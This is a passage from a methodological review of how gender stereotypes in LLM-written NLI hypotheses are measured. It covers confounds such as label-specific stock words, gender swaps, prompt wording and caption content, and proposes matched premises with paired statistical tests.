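Newer models still leave such cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a hypothesis-only classifier on MNLI and tested it on sentences written by GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. It scored 65.5% on sentences in MNLI's usual style, compared with 54.3% on MNLI itself. On sentences in a style meant to avoid cues, it scored 41.9%. Of the contradictions in the usual style, 39% contained a negation word, while none in the other style did. Prompt writers can therefore partly control these cues.

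These results show how much of the wording depends on the label. They aren't evidence of stereotypes, because a classifier could score 96% on sentences with no gender bias.

### How stock phrases distort a gender list

Stock phrases reduce the number of informative sentences. For example, if GPT-4 writes that hikers, cooks and cyclists of either gender go to the pool, those replies contain little evidence about which words it associates with women or men.

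Stock phrases can also create a false gender difference. Suppose a model writes "swimming in a pool" unless the caption already describes someone swimming, in which case it writes "reading a book". If more captions describe boys swimming than girls swimming, "reading" will look like a word for boys, even though the model applied the same rule to both groups and the difference came from the captions.

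Pooling the three labels, as the main lists do, causes a further problem. Models often replace "woman" or "man" with "person" in entailments, so the gender terms that remain are concentrated under the other two labels. An invented example shows the effect:

| Label | Sentences | Containing "woman" | Containing "bench" | Containing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 10,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
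| Neutral | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Contradiction | 10,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 60 |
| All | 30,000 | 2,200 | 600 | 60 |

Among the contradictions, "woman" occurs in 10% of all sentences and in 10% of those with "bench", so the two words are unrelated. But in the pooled data, 44 sentences would contain both words by chance and 60 actually do, which gives "bench" a PMI of 0.31 with "woman". Its PMI with "man" would also be positive, for the same reason. Counting each label separately removes this error.

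"Dress" has a dagger in the GPT-4 list for "woman", and Proebsting and Poliak read it as a sign that the model associates women with appearance. But 80% of GPT-4's sentences containing "dress" are contradictions, so the association probably comes mostly from scenes that GPT-4 invented to be false, rather than from claims about what the women in the photos were wearing. Choosing a dress can still reflect a stereotype, since GPT-4 could have invented something else.

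Comparing each gender list with the same model's give-away words identifies many of these cases. "Activity", "engaging" and "subject", the three words with daggers that stood out in the lists for boy, girl, male and female, are all give-aways for the label they appear under. Llama 2 probably links "engaging" and "activity" to boys because captions often describe boys playing, and it generalizes play to "engaging in a physical activity". Similarly, Mistral 7B's contradiction list for "male" includes "subject", "bench" and "sitting", which are all stock contradiction words for that model.

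The race lists are an even clearer case. In GPT-4's contradictions, "swimming" appears in the lists for "african", "caucasian" and "indian". Someone who saw only one of those lists might mistake the word for a sign of a stereotype.

A word that reveals the label can still express a stereotype, so researchers shouldn't delete words automatically based on the comparison. They should instead check whether the model writes the word at different rates for women and men under the same label.

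### Words copied from the dog example

Some stock words also occur in the prompt's example about two dogs. "There" is the first word of the example's true sentence, and 99% of Mistral 7B's sentences containing it are entailments. In Mistral 7B's contradictions, "The", "sitting" and "couch" are give-aways that come from the example's false sentence, "The pets are sitting on a couch". "Catch", from the example's possible sentence about puppies chasing a stick, is a neutral give-away for Llama 2.

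Proebsting and Poliak suggest that the models copied these words, since language models often repeat features of the examples they receive. They also count "Someone" as a word from the example, but the sentence begins "Some puppies", so Llama 2's "Someone" must have come from elsewhere.

Copying from the prompt is plausible, especially for Mistral 7B, whose most common contradiction has almost the same form as the one in the prompt. But "outdoors" is an obvious generalization for many photos, and putting someone on a couch is an obvious way to contradict a sentence about running. "Couch" also predicts the label in SNLI, where people wrote the sentences after seeing the same example. GPT-4's "swimming in a pool" doesn't come from the prompt.

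To test whether words are copied from the example or come from habit, a researcher could replace the dogs with, say, a train crossing a bridge, run the same captions again and see which words become rarer. If "couch" almost disappears, the dog example was the cause.

The dog example at least contains no women or men. If it had described a woman cooking, the model might have copied "cooking" into sentences about women, and the results would have reflected the prompt rather than the model's own associations. New examples should not mention people for the same reason.

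### What "business" means in a false sentence

GPT-4's contradiction list for "women" includes "suits", "meeting" and "business", which Proebsting and Poliak see as a possible gender bias. There are at least three ways to explain these words:

- GPT-4 treats business as something women don't do, so a business meeting seems like a good false description of them.
- GPT-4 made the caption false by replacing the women with men, and then put the men in suits and sent them to a meeting.
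- GPT-4 needed any scene that didn't fit the photo, and an office was convenient.

The list includes "men", marked with a dagger, which supports the *gender swap* explanation. The list for "woman" likewise contains "man" and "suit", and Llama 2's list for "women" contains "men" and "football". Crowdworkers seem to have used the same tactic.

A swap can still involve a stereotype, but one about men. If GPT-4 writes "Men in suits are having a business meeting", it has associated men with business but hasn't described women as unsuited to it.

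The contradiction label only means that a sentence is false of one photo, so a contradiction about a woman needn't describe something the model associates less with women. Mistral 7B's contradictions for "woman" include "makeup" and "shopping", and it would be absurd to conclude that the model doesn't associate these with women. It probably kept the woman and chose an activity it associates with women, as it did when it wrote that two hikers were shopping for clothes.

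By that logic, "business" would be a counter-stereotype if GPT-4 kept the women in the sentence and wrote that they were in a meeting. The same word can therefore count for or against a stereotype, depending on whom it describes.

### Recounting without the gender swaps

The three explanations predict different results if a researcher removes the swapped sentences and counts again:

| Explanation | Expected result |
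|---|---|
| GPT-4 treats business as something women don't do | "Business" stays more common after captions about women than after captions about men |
| GPT-4 swapped in men, and business followed | The excess after captions about women disappears with the swaps |
| GPT-4 picked any scene that didn't fit | "Business" is about equally common for women and men, with or without the swaps |

The recount starts with captions that mention only women or only men. A program then sorts the contradictions by whether they keep the caption's gender, change it, mention both genders or mention neither. The program needs a word list that includes words such as "lady", "wife", "his" and "businessmen" as well as the query terms. It also needs a rule for sentences like Llama 2's "A couple is having a picnic in a park", which may or may not include one of the hikers. A person should check a sample of the results.

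Suppose the results for "business" looked like this:

| Contradictions | After captions about women | After captions about men |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80 of 8,000 (1.0%) | 64 of 16,000 (0.4%) |
| Gender swapped | 52 of 1,000 (5.2%) | 4 of 1,000 (0.4%) |
| All others | 28 of 7,000 (0.4%) | 60 of 15,000 (0.4%) |

In these invented data, the model writes "business" 2.5 times as often after captions about women as after captions about men, but the whole difference comes from sentences in which it replaced the women with men. The 5.2% figure is still worth reporting because it describes the men the model introduces.

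If "business" had stayed more common for women, that wouldn't prove that the model considers business unfeminine. Fewer captions about women may describe offices, so an office would more often be a suitable false scene for them. Captions that already mention business should be left out of both groups, but only matched premises would fully settle the question.

Removing swaps can bias the recount, because the model chose which captions to swap. It might have swapped mainly short captions, which would leave longer ones in the recount. A report should therefore give the results with and without swaps. It should also give how often the model swapped women for men and men for women, because a difference between those rates would itself be a gender difference.

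GPT-4's contradiction lists for "male" and "female" show why the recount matters. Both lists include "skiing" and "mountain", which suggests that GPT-4 uses a stock scene for anyone. But "cooking" is only in the list for "male", and "basketball" is only in the list for "female". If "cooking" occurs in sentences about a woman, GPT-4 swapped the gender and then chose a stereotyped activity. If it occurs in sentences that keep the man, GPT-4 just wrote another false scene, with an activity that goes against the stereotype.

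The printed lists can't settle this, and chance could explain part of it. "Cooking" occurs in about 4% of all the contradictions GPT-4 wrote. If "male" occurred in only 20 captions, "cooking" would reach the minimum of three sentences by chance about 4% of the time. Several other activities and places are about as common, so one or two of them could easily appear in a short list by chance.

The recount wouldn't require new model replies. Rudinger and May's published code reads sentence pairs from a file, so a researcher could remove the swapped pairs and run the same count on the rest.

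Gender swaps can also affect models trained on the sentences. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (2022) describes a model trained on SNLI that could label "a man" a contradiction when the premise mentioned a girl and "another person", although the other person might be a man. The model could also treat a tattooed basketball player as a man. Frequent swaps in the training data may have contributed to the first error, but they wouldn't explain the second.

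### How much the wording of the prompt matters

All the models' lists come from one prompt, a limitation that Proebsting and Poliak acknowledge. They cite *State of What Art?*, in which Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that rewording an instruction could greatly change both a model's score and its rank. In *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024) found that rankings of models by social bias also changed with the prompt.

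The most relevant experiments on gender are in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, September 2025), which gave six open models short descriptions of a person with a physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair. It measured how likely each model was to refer to the person as "he", "she" or "they" in four tasks: continuing the description, giving a word association, choosing a word from a list and choosing a sentence from a list.

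The prompts varied in whether they contained an explicit instruction and whether they mentioned gender. In the association task, for example, one version asked for the "word" that came to mind and another for the "gendered pronoun". This gives four versions, although some tasks couldn't work without an instruction.

To measure the shift, they added up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the three pronouns and divided by two. If "he" falls from 70% to 30%, "she" rises from 20% to 30% and "they" rises from 10% to 40%, the shift is (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3) / 2, or 0.4. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means a complete change.

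The average shift was about 0.5 for most models. Mentioning gender had the larger effect, around 0.6 for most models, but it hardly affected Llama 3.1 8B. Prompts that looked more like a gender test made "he" less likely and "they" more likely, with "she" in between.

Gao and Kreiss then added a few words to two published tests. In one, they put "Gender Bias Test:" before each question. The bias score of Google's largest Flan-T5 model fell from 0.80 to 0.19, and a smaller version's score went from 0.42 to −0.10, which reversed the direction of the bias. In the other test, they asked models to complete a description "while inferring the described person's gender". All three of that test's bias scores fell in all four models.

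These results support the decision not to mention gender in the NLI prompt. They don't show that harmless rewording would shift its results by 0.5, because asking for a gendered pronoun differs from asking for a word. The NLI prompt also contains many instructions and repeats the text of a well-known dataset. Gao and Kreiss recommend avoiding heavy instructions, but this probe needs them.

*BiAxisBias* (2026) gives a better estimate of the effect of rewording alone. Five wordings with the same meaning changed the outcome in 17.1% of 1,600 combinations of model and statement. Some of these changes came from randomness in the replies. On average, 10.5% of outcomes changed across three wordings, while 6.3% changed across three runs of an identical prompt, so more than half of the apparent effect of rewording would have occurred without it. Bias scores still varied by 5 to 14 percentage points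 between wordings, depending on the model.

Some biases persist when the prompt is reworded. *SPAGBias* (2026) tested which gender models associate with different kinds of places and pooled the answers to several prompts. Nearly all the models still favored one gender for most places. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), which studied bias about places rather than gender, tried four rewordings on two recent closed models, including GPT-6 Luna. Neither model was less biased under the original wording, so there was no sign that developers had trained either one to pass that test.

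The answer format can also affect the measured bias. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small models on the same gender questions with fixed options, rating scales or free answers. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three with fixed options and the least biased with free answers, partly because models more often avoided a definite answer when they could write freely. In the NLI probe, a model can similarly avoid specifying a gender by writing "person".

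### How many wordings to use and how to report them

Ten prompts would be a reasonable number for a repeat, though this is a judgment based on statistics and cost, since nobody seems to have tested how much the word lists change with wording. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, the true spread could plausibly be almost three times the measured spread with five prompts, but less than twice with ten. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) used 54 prompt variations and 25 replies to each prompt, but its models only had to choose between short answers, which costs less than writing three captions.

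A good set of prompts would combine five versions of the instructions with two examples, the one about dogs and another without people. One of the ten prompts would be the original, for comparison with the earlier results. With this design, researchers could measure separately how much the instructions and the example affect the words. None of the prompts should mention gender or stereotypes.

Every prompt should use the same captions, because otherwise a difference between prompts could come from the photos. Running ten prompts on about 4,450 captions would cost about as much as Proebsting and Poliak's single prompt on 44,543, but a rare word such as "sewing" might then occur only once or twice per prompt. The comparison should therefore use groups of words, such as housework or paid work, chosen before anyone sees the results.

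The researcher should also run the original prompt several times to measure the randomness in the replies. A result might then read: "Housework words were 2.1 times as common for women as for men in the median prompt. The ratio ranged from 1.4 to 3.0 across ten prompts and from 1.9 to 2.3 across five runs of the original." In this invented example, the direction held for every prompt, and wording affected the ratio more than chance did.

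The report should print the ratio for each prompt, because an average alone would hide a prompt that reversed the result. For each word, it can give the number of prompts in which the word met the minimum count and was more common for women than for men. A word that meets both conditions in nine prompts out of ten is much better evidence than one that tops the list for a single prompt.

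## Words that come from the captions and from the gender terms themselves

If captions about women and captions about men describe different scenes, a model will produce gendered word lists just by staying on topic. The gender terms can also create a pattern, because a word like "boy" indicates age as well as gender. Researchers have to rule out both explanations before they can describe a pattern as elicitation bias.

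### Who does what in the captions

No one seems to have published a count of the gender terms in SNLI's premises. The closest figures are in *DataLab* (Xiao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), which compares the dataset's words with lists of male and female terms and reports 0.62 for male terms and 0.38 for female ones. These add up to 1, so they are probably shares of all the gendered words. The count seems to include both the captions and the crowdworkers' sentences, so the captions alone could be more or less balanced.

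The lists become gendered when the men and women in the captions are doing different things. Having more men in the captions doesn't by itself produce gendered lists, because PMI accounts for how often each gender term occurs.

COCO, another large set of photo captions by crowdworkers, shows some evidence of this. Sabir and Padró (2023), in *Women Wearing Lipstick*, put its imbalance at about three to one in favor of men. They also looked at which gender seven image-captioning programs mentioned alongside particular objects in COCO photos. Depending on the program, men made up 89% to 97% of the mentions for skateboards, but only 47% to 58% for kitchens.

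Such programs may exaggerate what people wrote. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (Bhargava, 2019) gives an example in which cooking was 33% more likely to involve women than men in a training set, and 68% more likely in the output of a model trained on it.

Sabir and Padró conclude that only gender-specific objects, such as lipstick, have a strong gender bias, which is hard to reconcile with the skateboards. For Flickr30k, the source of SNLI's captions, they used word embeddings to measure how close the objects in the photos were to "man" and "woman". The averages were nearly even, but objects that lean strongly in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

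Caption writers can add to the imbalance. The Flickr30k instructions, which van Miltenburg and colleagues reprint, told them not to make "unfounded assumptions about what is occurring". According to *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* (2020), they often speculated anyway. Bhargava shows a COCO photo of a motorcyclist whose gender isn't visible, yet three of the five describers wrote "man", probably because of the motorcycle.

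A person's gender can also change what others mention when describing them. *How Do We Talk about Other People?* describes an experiment in which crowdworkers labeled photos of men and women of various races, all in the same pose and grey T-shirt. The labels often differed by gender and race.

Van Miltenburg found examples of gendered assumptions in Flickr30k, but he counted only mentions of ethnicity, so the size of the gender imbalance in the dataset's scenes is still unknown. Anyone with the SNLI files could measure it by counting how often words such as "pitch", "kitchen" and "office" occur in captions with each gender term. A study that publishes word lists should publish those counts too.

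### Why removing the caption's words isn't enough

The filter Proebsting and Poliak used removes words repeated from the caption, but not words suggested by its topic. For example, a caption about a boy on a pitch makes the word "football" more likely, and the word passes the filter because the caption doesn't contain it.

Suppose a model writes "football" in half of its replies to captions that mention a pitch and in none of its other replies, regardless of gender.

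| Captions | "Football" after captions about boys | "Football" after captions about girls |
|---|---|---|
| With a pitch | 300 of 600 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Without a pitch | 0 of 9,400 | 0 of 9,800 |
| All | 300 of 10,000 (3%) | 100 of 10,000 (1%) |

Overall, "football" is three times as common for boys as for girls. With this many replies, the difference would be statistically significant, and more data would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

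In this example, comparing only the captions with a pitch solves the problem, because the rates are then equal. But real captions differ in many details. The boys on a pitch might be near a goal and the girls might be holding sticks, so "football" would suit one group and "hockey" the other. A researcher can't sort captions by every detail that might matter, so matched premises are a better solution.

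### What each gender term adds

"Boy" and "girl" indicate age as well as gender. Words such as "homework" and "playground" suit any child, so it makes sense to compare "boy" with "girl" but not with "man" or "woman".

Even the comparison between "boy" and "girl" is uneven, because people often call adult women girls. In the Flickr30k photo that several describers took to show a boss and a worker, two of the five called the woman a "girl" and none called the man a "boy". If some of the girls in the captions are adults, words like "office" or "boyfriend" could be more common for girls than for boys just because the girls are older on average.

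"Men" and "women" refer to groups, and a group in a photo is often a team, a crew or a party. This may partly explain why the models' work-related words are concentrated in the lists for "men" and mostly absent from those for "man". The fair comparison for "men" is with "women", since both are plural.

"Male" and "female" are often adjectives. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that someone describing a basketball game can write "man playing basketball" or "male basketball player". The second phrase presents basketball as part of who the man is rather than something he is doing at that moment. Captions with "male" or "female" may therefore name more occupations and sports than captions with "man" or "woman".

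People also often state someone's sex when it is unexpected for the role, as in "female surgeon" or "male nurse". Van Miltenburg describes this as a form of linguistic bias. This habit could fill the list for "female" with roles in which people don't expect women, making the model look less stereotyped than it is. The word "athlete" in GPT-4's list for "female" might come from captions of this kind.

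The opposite happens when caption writers leave the gender out. As van Miltenburg notes, "baseball player" probably refers to a man. A count that starts from gender terms misses such captions, and with them many men in the roles where people most expect men.

"Beard" is among the top ten words for "man" in both GPT-4's and Llama 2's main lists. This association comes more from biology than from stereotype, since nearly all people with beards are men. "Shaving" is in the same two lists and is also partly biological, although women shave too. The captions may encourage such words, because the people who described Flickr30k's images paid close attention to facial hair. Van Miltenburg and colleagues found that the descriptions varied in at least six properties of facial hair, including color, length and neatness.

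Clothing words such as "tie", "dress" and "bikini" depend on custom. Most people who wear bikinis are women, so the link is accurate, but a caption about a woman hiking gives no reason to mention one. A better comparison groups all the words for appearance, including "beard" and "tie" as well as "dress" and "heels", and measures how often they appear in a model's replies about women and about men. If 12% of the replies about women mention appearance and 5% of those about men do, biology can't easily explain the gap.

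### Factual gender and stereotypes inside a model

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) distinguish factual gender from stereotypical gender. Factual gender is part of a word's meaning, so "she" is the correct pronoun for "the sister". Stereotypical gender is a social expectation, such as "she" for "the nurse". They wrote 91,490 test prompts that cover both kinds and used 6,992 of them to study two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B.

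The researchers first looked for the parts of each network that produce gendered answers. A *circuit* is a set of connections that can reproduce most of a model's behavior on one task, in this case at least 80% of it. The circuit that Llama used to guess gender from stereotyped words fully reproduced its behavior on prompts that gave the gender in a pronoun. Llama apparently uses many of the same connections to identify gender from a pronoun and to guess it from a word like "nurse".

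They then switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to Llama's stereotyped guesses. The share of stereotyped prompts on which Llama preferred the stereotyped answer fell from 79% to 53%. Accuracy on factual prompts also fell, from 100% to about 90%. Testing only stereotyped prompts would not have revealed this loss of accuracy.

Word lists could mislead in the same way. If an updated model writes "sewing" less often for women, its developers may have weakened a stereotype, or they may have made the model worse at handling gender in general. Keeping synonyms and pronouns in a separate list helps to tell these apart. If "sewing" becomes rarer while "lady" and "her" stay as common, the change is more likely to be specific to the stereotype. If all three become rarer, the model may be confusing genders or just writing "person" more often, and someone should read the replies to find out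 which.

Words like "beard" need a category of their own because they don't fit either of Veloso and Schütze's. Many men have no beard, so having one isn't part of the meaning of "man", but it isn't merely a social expectation either.

### A few models and 2,500 people

Proebsting and Poliak acknowledge that the comparison between the models and SNLI's crowdworkers is uneven. SNLI's workers wrote around 228 sentences each on average, while a single model wrote all the sentences in each new dataset.

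An SNLI word list is an average over many people. If "gossip" ranks high in the list for "women", most workers may have been slightly inclined to write it, or a few dozen may have written it constantly. A model's list describes one system at one set of settings, so even if the two lists were identical, the model would not necessarily be as stereotyped as a typical worker.

Unlike the models, the workers could also ask questions and remember what they had already written. This difference, rather than stronger associations, may explain some of the models' repetition.

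A repeat of the study could reduce the gap by adding the workers' list of frequently asked questions to the prompt and showing the model its last few replies. It could also spread the captions over many models and several prompts, so that no single writer dominates. However, if the model saw its earlier replies, the replies would no longer be independent, and a gendered word could carry over from one caption to the next.

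For these reasons, differences between one model's replies about women and its replies about men are better evidence than differences between a model's replies and SNLI. Both sets of replies come from the same model under the same conditions.

### How to build matched premises

Researchers have used matching in NLI before. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) pairs one premise with two hypotheses that differ only in gender, and tests whether a model labels them differently. Studying elicitation bias requires changing the gender term in the premise instead and having the model write the hypothesis.

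1. **Choose captions that suit any gender.** Take half of them from captions about women and half from captions about men, because a random sample would probably contain more men's scenes. Use only one caption per photo. Leave out captions with beards, pregnancies or names, and those that mention both a woman and a man. Then replace the gender term with a blank and ask several people whether the sentence would sound ordinary with either word.

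2. **Write three versions of each caption.** For example, "A boy is running across a pitch" becomes "A girl is running across a pitch" and "A child is running across a pitch". For adults, the neutral word can be "person". Pronouns have to change too, so "his" becomes "her" or "their", and nothing else should change.

3. **Sample repeatedly.** Send every version to the model several times, in separate requests and in random order, with the same prompt and settings. One reply may contain "football" by luck, while ten replies give a rough idea of how likely the word is for that caption.

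4. **Treat the caption as the unit of analysis.** Five hundred captions with ten replies per version produce 10,000 replies for boys and girls, but they are still only 500 comparisons, because replies to the same caption resemble each other.

A computer can help with the first step. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) scores words by how strongly they occur with "she" and "he" in the Pile, a large collection of training text. Researchers can then keep only sentences whose words all score close to zero. But only 42% of the words occur with both pronouns, and the rest have no usable score. Some of the counts for "he" may also come from Spanish, where "he" is a form of "to have". The scores are useful for discarding obvious cases, but people should make the final choice.

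A strict limit on the scores would also remove ordinary scenes that are associated more with one gender, such as someone cooking. Matched captions can include these scenes because both versions describe the same activity. The caption only has to sound normal for either gender.

The neutral version shows which gender term is responsible for a difference. If "football" appears in 20% of the replies about boys, 19% of those about children and 15% of those about girls, the word "girl" seems to make the model less likely to write "football". This reading could be wrong, because the model may associate "child" with boys, just as readers imagine a man when they read "baseball player".

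### Testing one word on 500 captions

The simplest test uses one reply per version. For each caption, a program records whether "football" appears in the reply about the boy and whether it appears in the reply about the girl. These counts are invented:

| | In the girl version | Not in the girl version |
|---|---|---|
| **In the boy version** | 60 | 40 |
| **Not in the boy version** | 15 | 385 |

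In 445 of the 500 pairs, "football" appeared in both versions or in neither, so those pairs don't favor either gender. In the other 55, it appeared in only one version. If the gender term had no effect, about half of these 55 pairs (27 or 28) would favor boys, but 40 do.

*McNemar's test* measures how surprising that split is. It squares the difference between the two counts and divides the result by their sum:

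(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 = 11.4

If gender made no difference, a value this high would occur less than once in 1,000 tries (p = 0.0008). An exact test, which is safer for small counts, gives p of about 0.001. A researcher who tests many words still has to correct for multiple comparisons.

The matching makes the test more sensitive. "Football" appears in 100 of the 500 replies about boys (20%) and 75 of the 500 about girls (15%). A test that ignored the pairs would give a p-value of about 0.04, because differences between captions would hide part of the effect of gender.

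Writing "boy" instead of "girl" raises the rate of "football" by 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 8), a real but moderate difference. The p-value doesn't measure the size of this effect.

The differences in outcome for the 55 captions can't all be attributed to gender, because the model picks its words at random and two runs of the same boy version would also disagree on some captions. Only the imbalance between 40 and 15 is evidence about gender. Running the boy version twice would show how much disagreement to expect from chance.

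With ten replies per version, each caption gives two rates instead of two yes-or-no answers. If "football" appears in seven of the ten replies about the boy and four of the ten about the girl, that caption's difference is 0.3. The researcher averages the differences across captions and estimates the uncertainty by resampling captions. Another option is the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which ranks the differences by absolute size and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative ones.

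Rare words need many more captions. In the exact test, a word can't reach significance at the 5% level unless at least six pairs differ, and with only six, all must differ in the same direction. A word such as "sewing" might appear once in 500 captions, so it is better to test a group of housework words chosen in advance.

### Matched controls in a study of semantic leakage

*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) used a similar design. *Semantic leakage* is the tendency of a word in the prompt to influence parts of the answer it shouldn't affect. For example, a model may write that a man who likes yellow drives a school bus.

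The first experiment tested whether this happens only when the irrelevant detail is about the person the model is asked about. In one prompt, Henry likes koalas and the model has to name Michael's favorite food. The matched control contains only the sentence about Michael's food. All nine models gave answers closer in meaning to the irrelevant detail when the prompt included it, even though it was about someone else. In four of the nine, the effect was stronger than when both sentences were about the same person.

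The gender experiment used 124 things that people associate with women or men, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store, and 21 neutral ones. The prompt described someone shopping at the store in the direct condition and walking past it in the indirect condition. The model predicted the person's gender. Each prompt had a control with a generic phrase, such as "Someone was walking down the street".

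Having a person merely walk past something associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all 124 items, the indirect shift was 73% as large as the direct one. In the four models without instruction training, Chen and colleagues also measured the probabilities of words such as "she" and "he" right after the scene-setting sentence. The indirect version shifted the odds toward the stereotyped gender for 119 of the 124 items and nearly doubled them on average.

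This study doesn't confirm the word lists, because it went from an object to a gender, whereas the NLI probe goes from a gender to other words. But it shows how a caption could add gendered words regardless of its gender term. A nail salon in the background might lead a model to write about women even if the caption is about a man. Matched premises control for this by keeping the salon in every version.

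The statistics followed the same principle as the fourth step above. Chen and colleagues wrote four versions of each sentence and sampled ten replies to every prompt, which gave more than 200,000 replies to prompts containing an object or activity. They calculated one rate per item and used the Wilcoxon test to compare it with the rate for its control, so the sample size was the number of items, not the number of replies.

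They admit that their controls weren't perfectly matched. "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and "Someone was walking down the street" differ in more than the mention of cosmetics. Indirect prompts with neutral items, such as a coffee shop, also shifted the probabilities slightly toward women in all four models. Replacing one gender term with another is less prone to this problem, but a repeat could still include a neutral replacement, such as "kid" for "child", to measure how much a change of wording alone affects the results.

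### What matching can't fix

Some captions sound odd for one gender. "A woman is trimming her beard" is grammatical, but a model may respond by mentioning a costume party or a circus. The difference between its responses to the male and female versions then reflects how unusual the situation is, as well as any association the model has with women. Less extreme cases, such as a boy in a tutu, are harder to judge, and two people may disagree about whether to keep them.

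Removing every odd caption could also make the study underestimate stereotypes, because the remaining scenes, such as someone reading a menu, may be the ones where stereotypes have the least influence. The best option is to analyze the odd captions separately. Van Miltenburg mentions research showing that people explain behavior more often when it goes against a stereotype. A researcher could test whether models do this by counting how often the neutral sentence adds a reason for what the boy in the tutu is doing.

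Changing the gender term can also change more than gender. "Girl" may suggest an older person than "boy" does. Stating the age, as in "a six-year-old girl", would fix this. "Female nurse" sounds redundant and "male nurse" doesn't, because people expect nurses to be women. Rewording can't remove that difference, since it is part of how English speakers use the words.

A model may also have seen SNLI captions and their hypotheses during training. If the original caption was about a boy, the model won't have seen the version about a girl, so some of the difference between their results could come from memorization. New captions avoid this problem. With SNLI captions, starting with equal numbers about boys and girls makes memorization less likely to favor one gender, and the two halves should give similar results.

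Matching also provides no human baseline for the changed captions, because the crowdworkers wrote answers only for the original ones. Collecting that baseline would require new writers who each see only one version of a caption.

Matched premises can show that the word "man" makes a model more likely to write "beard", but people still have to decide whether that association is a stereotype.

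## Checking the word lists against other tests of gender bias

The word lists all come from one kind of task, so they don't show whether models express the same stereotypes in other tasks. Researchers have used the three NLI labels in reverse, had models sort words into groups, and counted the words in stories.

### Asking for the label instead of the sentence

In the probe, a model gets a premise and a label and writes the hypothesis. In a *label-prediction test*, it gets both sentences and predicts the label. Suppose the premise is "The nurse is playing tennis" and the hypothesis is "The woman is playing tennis". The right label is neutral, because the nurse could be a man. A model that labels the pair "entailment" may be relying on an association between nurses and women.

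This kind of test has a right answer, so nobody has to judge whether a sentence the model wrote is stereotyped. But the researcher has to pick the stereotypes beforehand. A label-prediction test about nurses and plumbers would not have revealed that two models wrote the word "tourists" after captions about Asian people.

Dev, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, generated more than two million pairs of this kind from a template. Each premise combined one of 164 occupations with an everyday action, such as eating a bagel or buying a car, and the hypothesis replaced the occupation with a gendered word. They left out occupations that specify a gender, such as "nun" and "salesman".

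They then trained three classifiers on SNLI, one each using GloVe word embeddings, an early language model called ELMo, and BERT. Their best-known score, *fraction neutral*, is the share of pairs that a classifier labels neutral. A perfect classifier would score 1. The three scored between 0.39 and 0.40, so they were wrong on about 60% of the pairs.

Some of the errors are hard to explain without a stereotype. The GloVe classifier assigned a 98% probability that "The nurse can afford a wagon" entails "The lady can afford a wagon". It assigned the same probability that "The mechanic can afford a pig" contradicts "The lady can afford a pig".

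Dev and colleagues also retrained the classifier after removing the direction that separates "he" from "she" in the GloVe embeddings. Its score rose from 0.39 to 0.52, while removing random directions barely changed the score. Gender information in the embeddings therefore caused some of the errors, but nearly half the answers were still wrong after the gender direction was removed.

### Separating stereotypes from plain mistakes

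Fraction neutral counts every wrong answer as bias. If a classifier predicts that "The nurse is playing tennis" contradicts "The woman is playing tennis", the prediction is wrong, but probably not because the classifier associates nurses with women.

Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference*, proposed a score called NLI-CoAL that takes the kind of error into account. They took human-written photo captions that mention a woman or a man and replaced that word with one of 271 occupations to make the premise. The pairs fall into three groups:

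| Group | Example | Answers counted as bias |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | nurse, woman | entailment |
| Anti-stereotyped | nurse, man | contradiction |
| No stereotype | accountant, man | entailment or contradiction |

The score is the average of the three rates:

NLI-CoAL = (entailment rate on stereotyped pairs + contradiction rate on anti-stereotyped pairs + non-neutral rate on the rest) / 3

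For an English BERT model trained on SNLI, the rates were 0.821, 0.501 and 0.541, which average to a score of 0.621. A score of 0 means no bias of this kind, and 1 is the maximum.

To test the score, Anantaprayoon and colleagues built models with known amounts of bias. They trained each model on 30,000 pairs, half correctly labeled as neutral and half labeled wrongly. Each wrong label either followed the stereotype or reversed it. Across eleven versions, the share of wrong labels that followed the stereotype rose from 0% to 100%.

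In English, NLI-CoAL had a correlation of 0.999 with the amount of bias introduced. Fraction neutral, reversed so that a higher value means more bias, had a correlation of −0.263. The results for Japanese and Chinese were similar.

These figures may overstate the gap in practice. The number of errors never changed, so a score that only counts errors could not change either. Anantaprayoon and colleagues add that the setting was narrow, with ten occupations of each type and few sentence patterns, and that almost any measure might get a near-perfect correlation there. When they tested five English models with ordinary training, both scores ranked the models in the same order.

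NLI-CoAL doesn't separate bias from error completely either. Three imaginary models show the problem, assuming the groups are of equal size:

| Model's answers | Share not neutral | NLI-CoAL |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the stereotypes, neutral on the rest | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Reverses the stereotypes, neutral on the rest | 0.67 | 0 |
| "Contradiction" for every pair | 1 | 0.67 |

A model that answers "contradiction" to every pair scores as high as one that follows every stereotype, even though its answer never changes with the gender or occupation. A Chinese model came close to this, choosing contradiction for more than 90% of the pairs in each group. It scored 0.634, slightly above the English BERT model. Anantaprayoon and colleagues recognized from the labels that this result was inconclusive, and suggested that the Chinese training data contained too few gender words.

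A simple precaution is to compare the same label across the first two groups. The English BERT model labelled 82% of the stereotyped pairs and 4% of the anti-stereotyped pairs "entailment". For the Chinese model, both figures were below 1%.

### Label prediction with newer models

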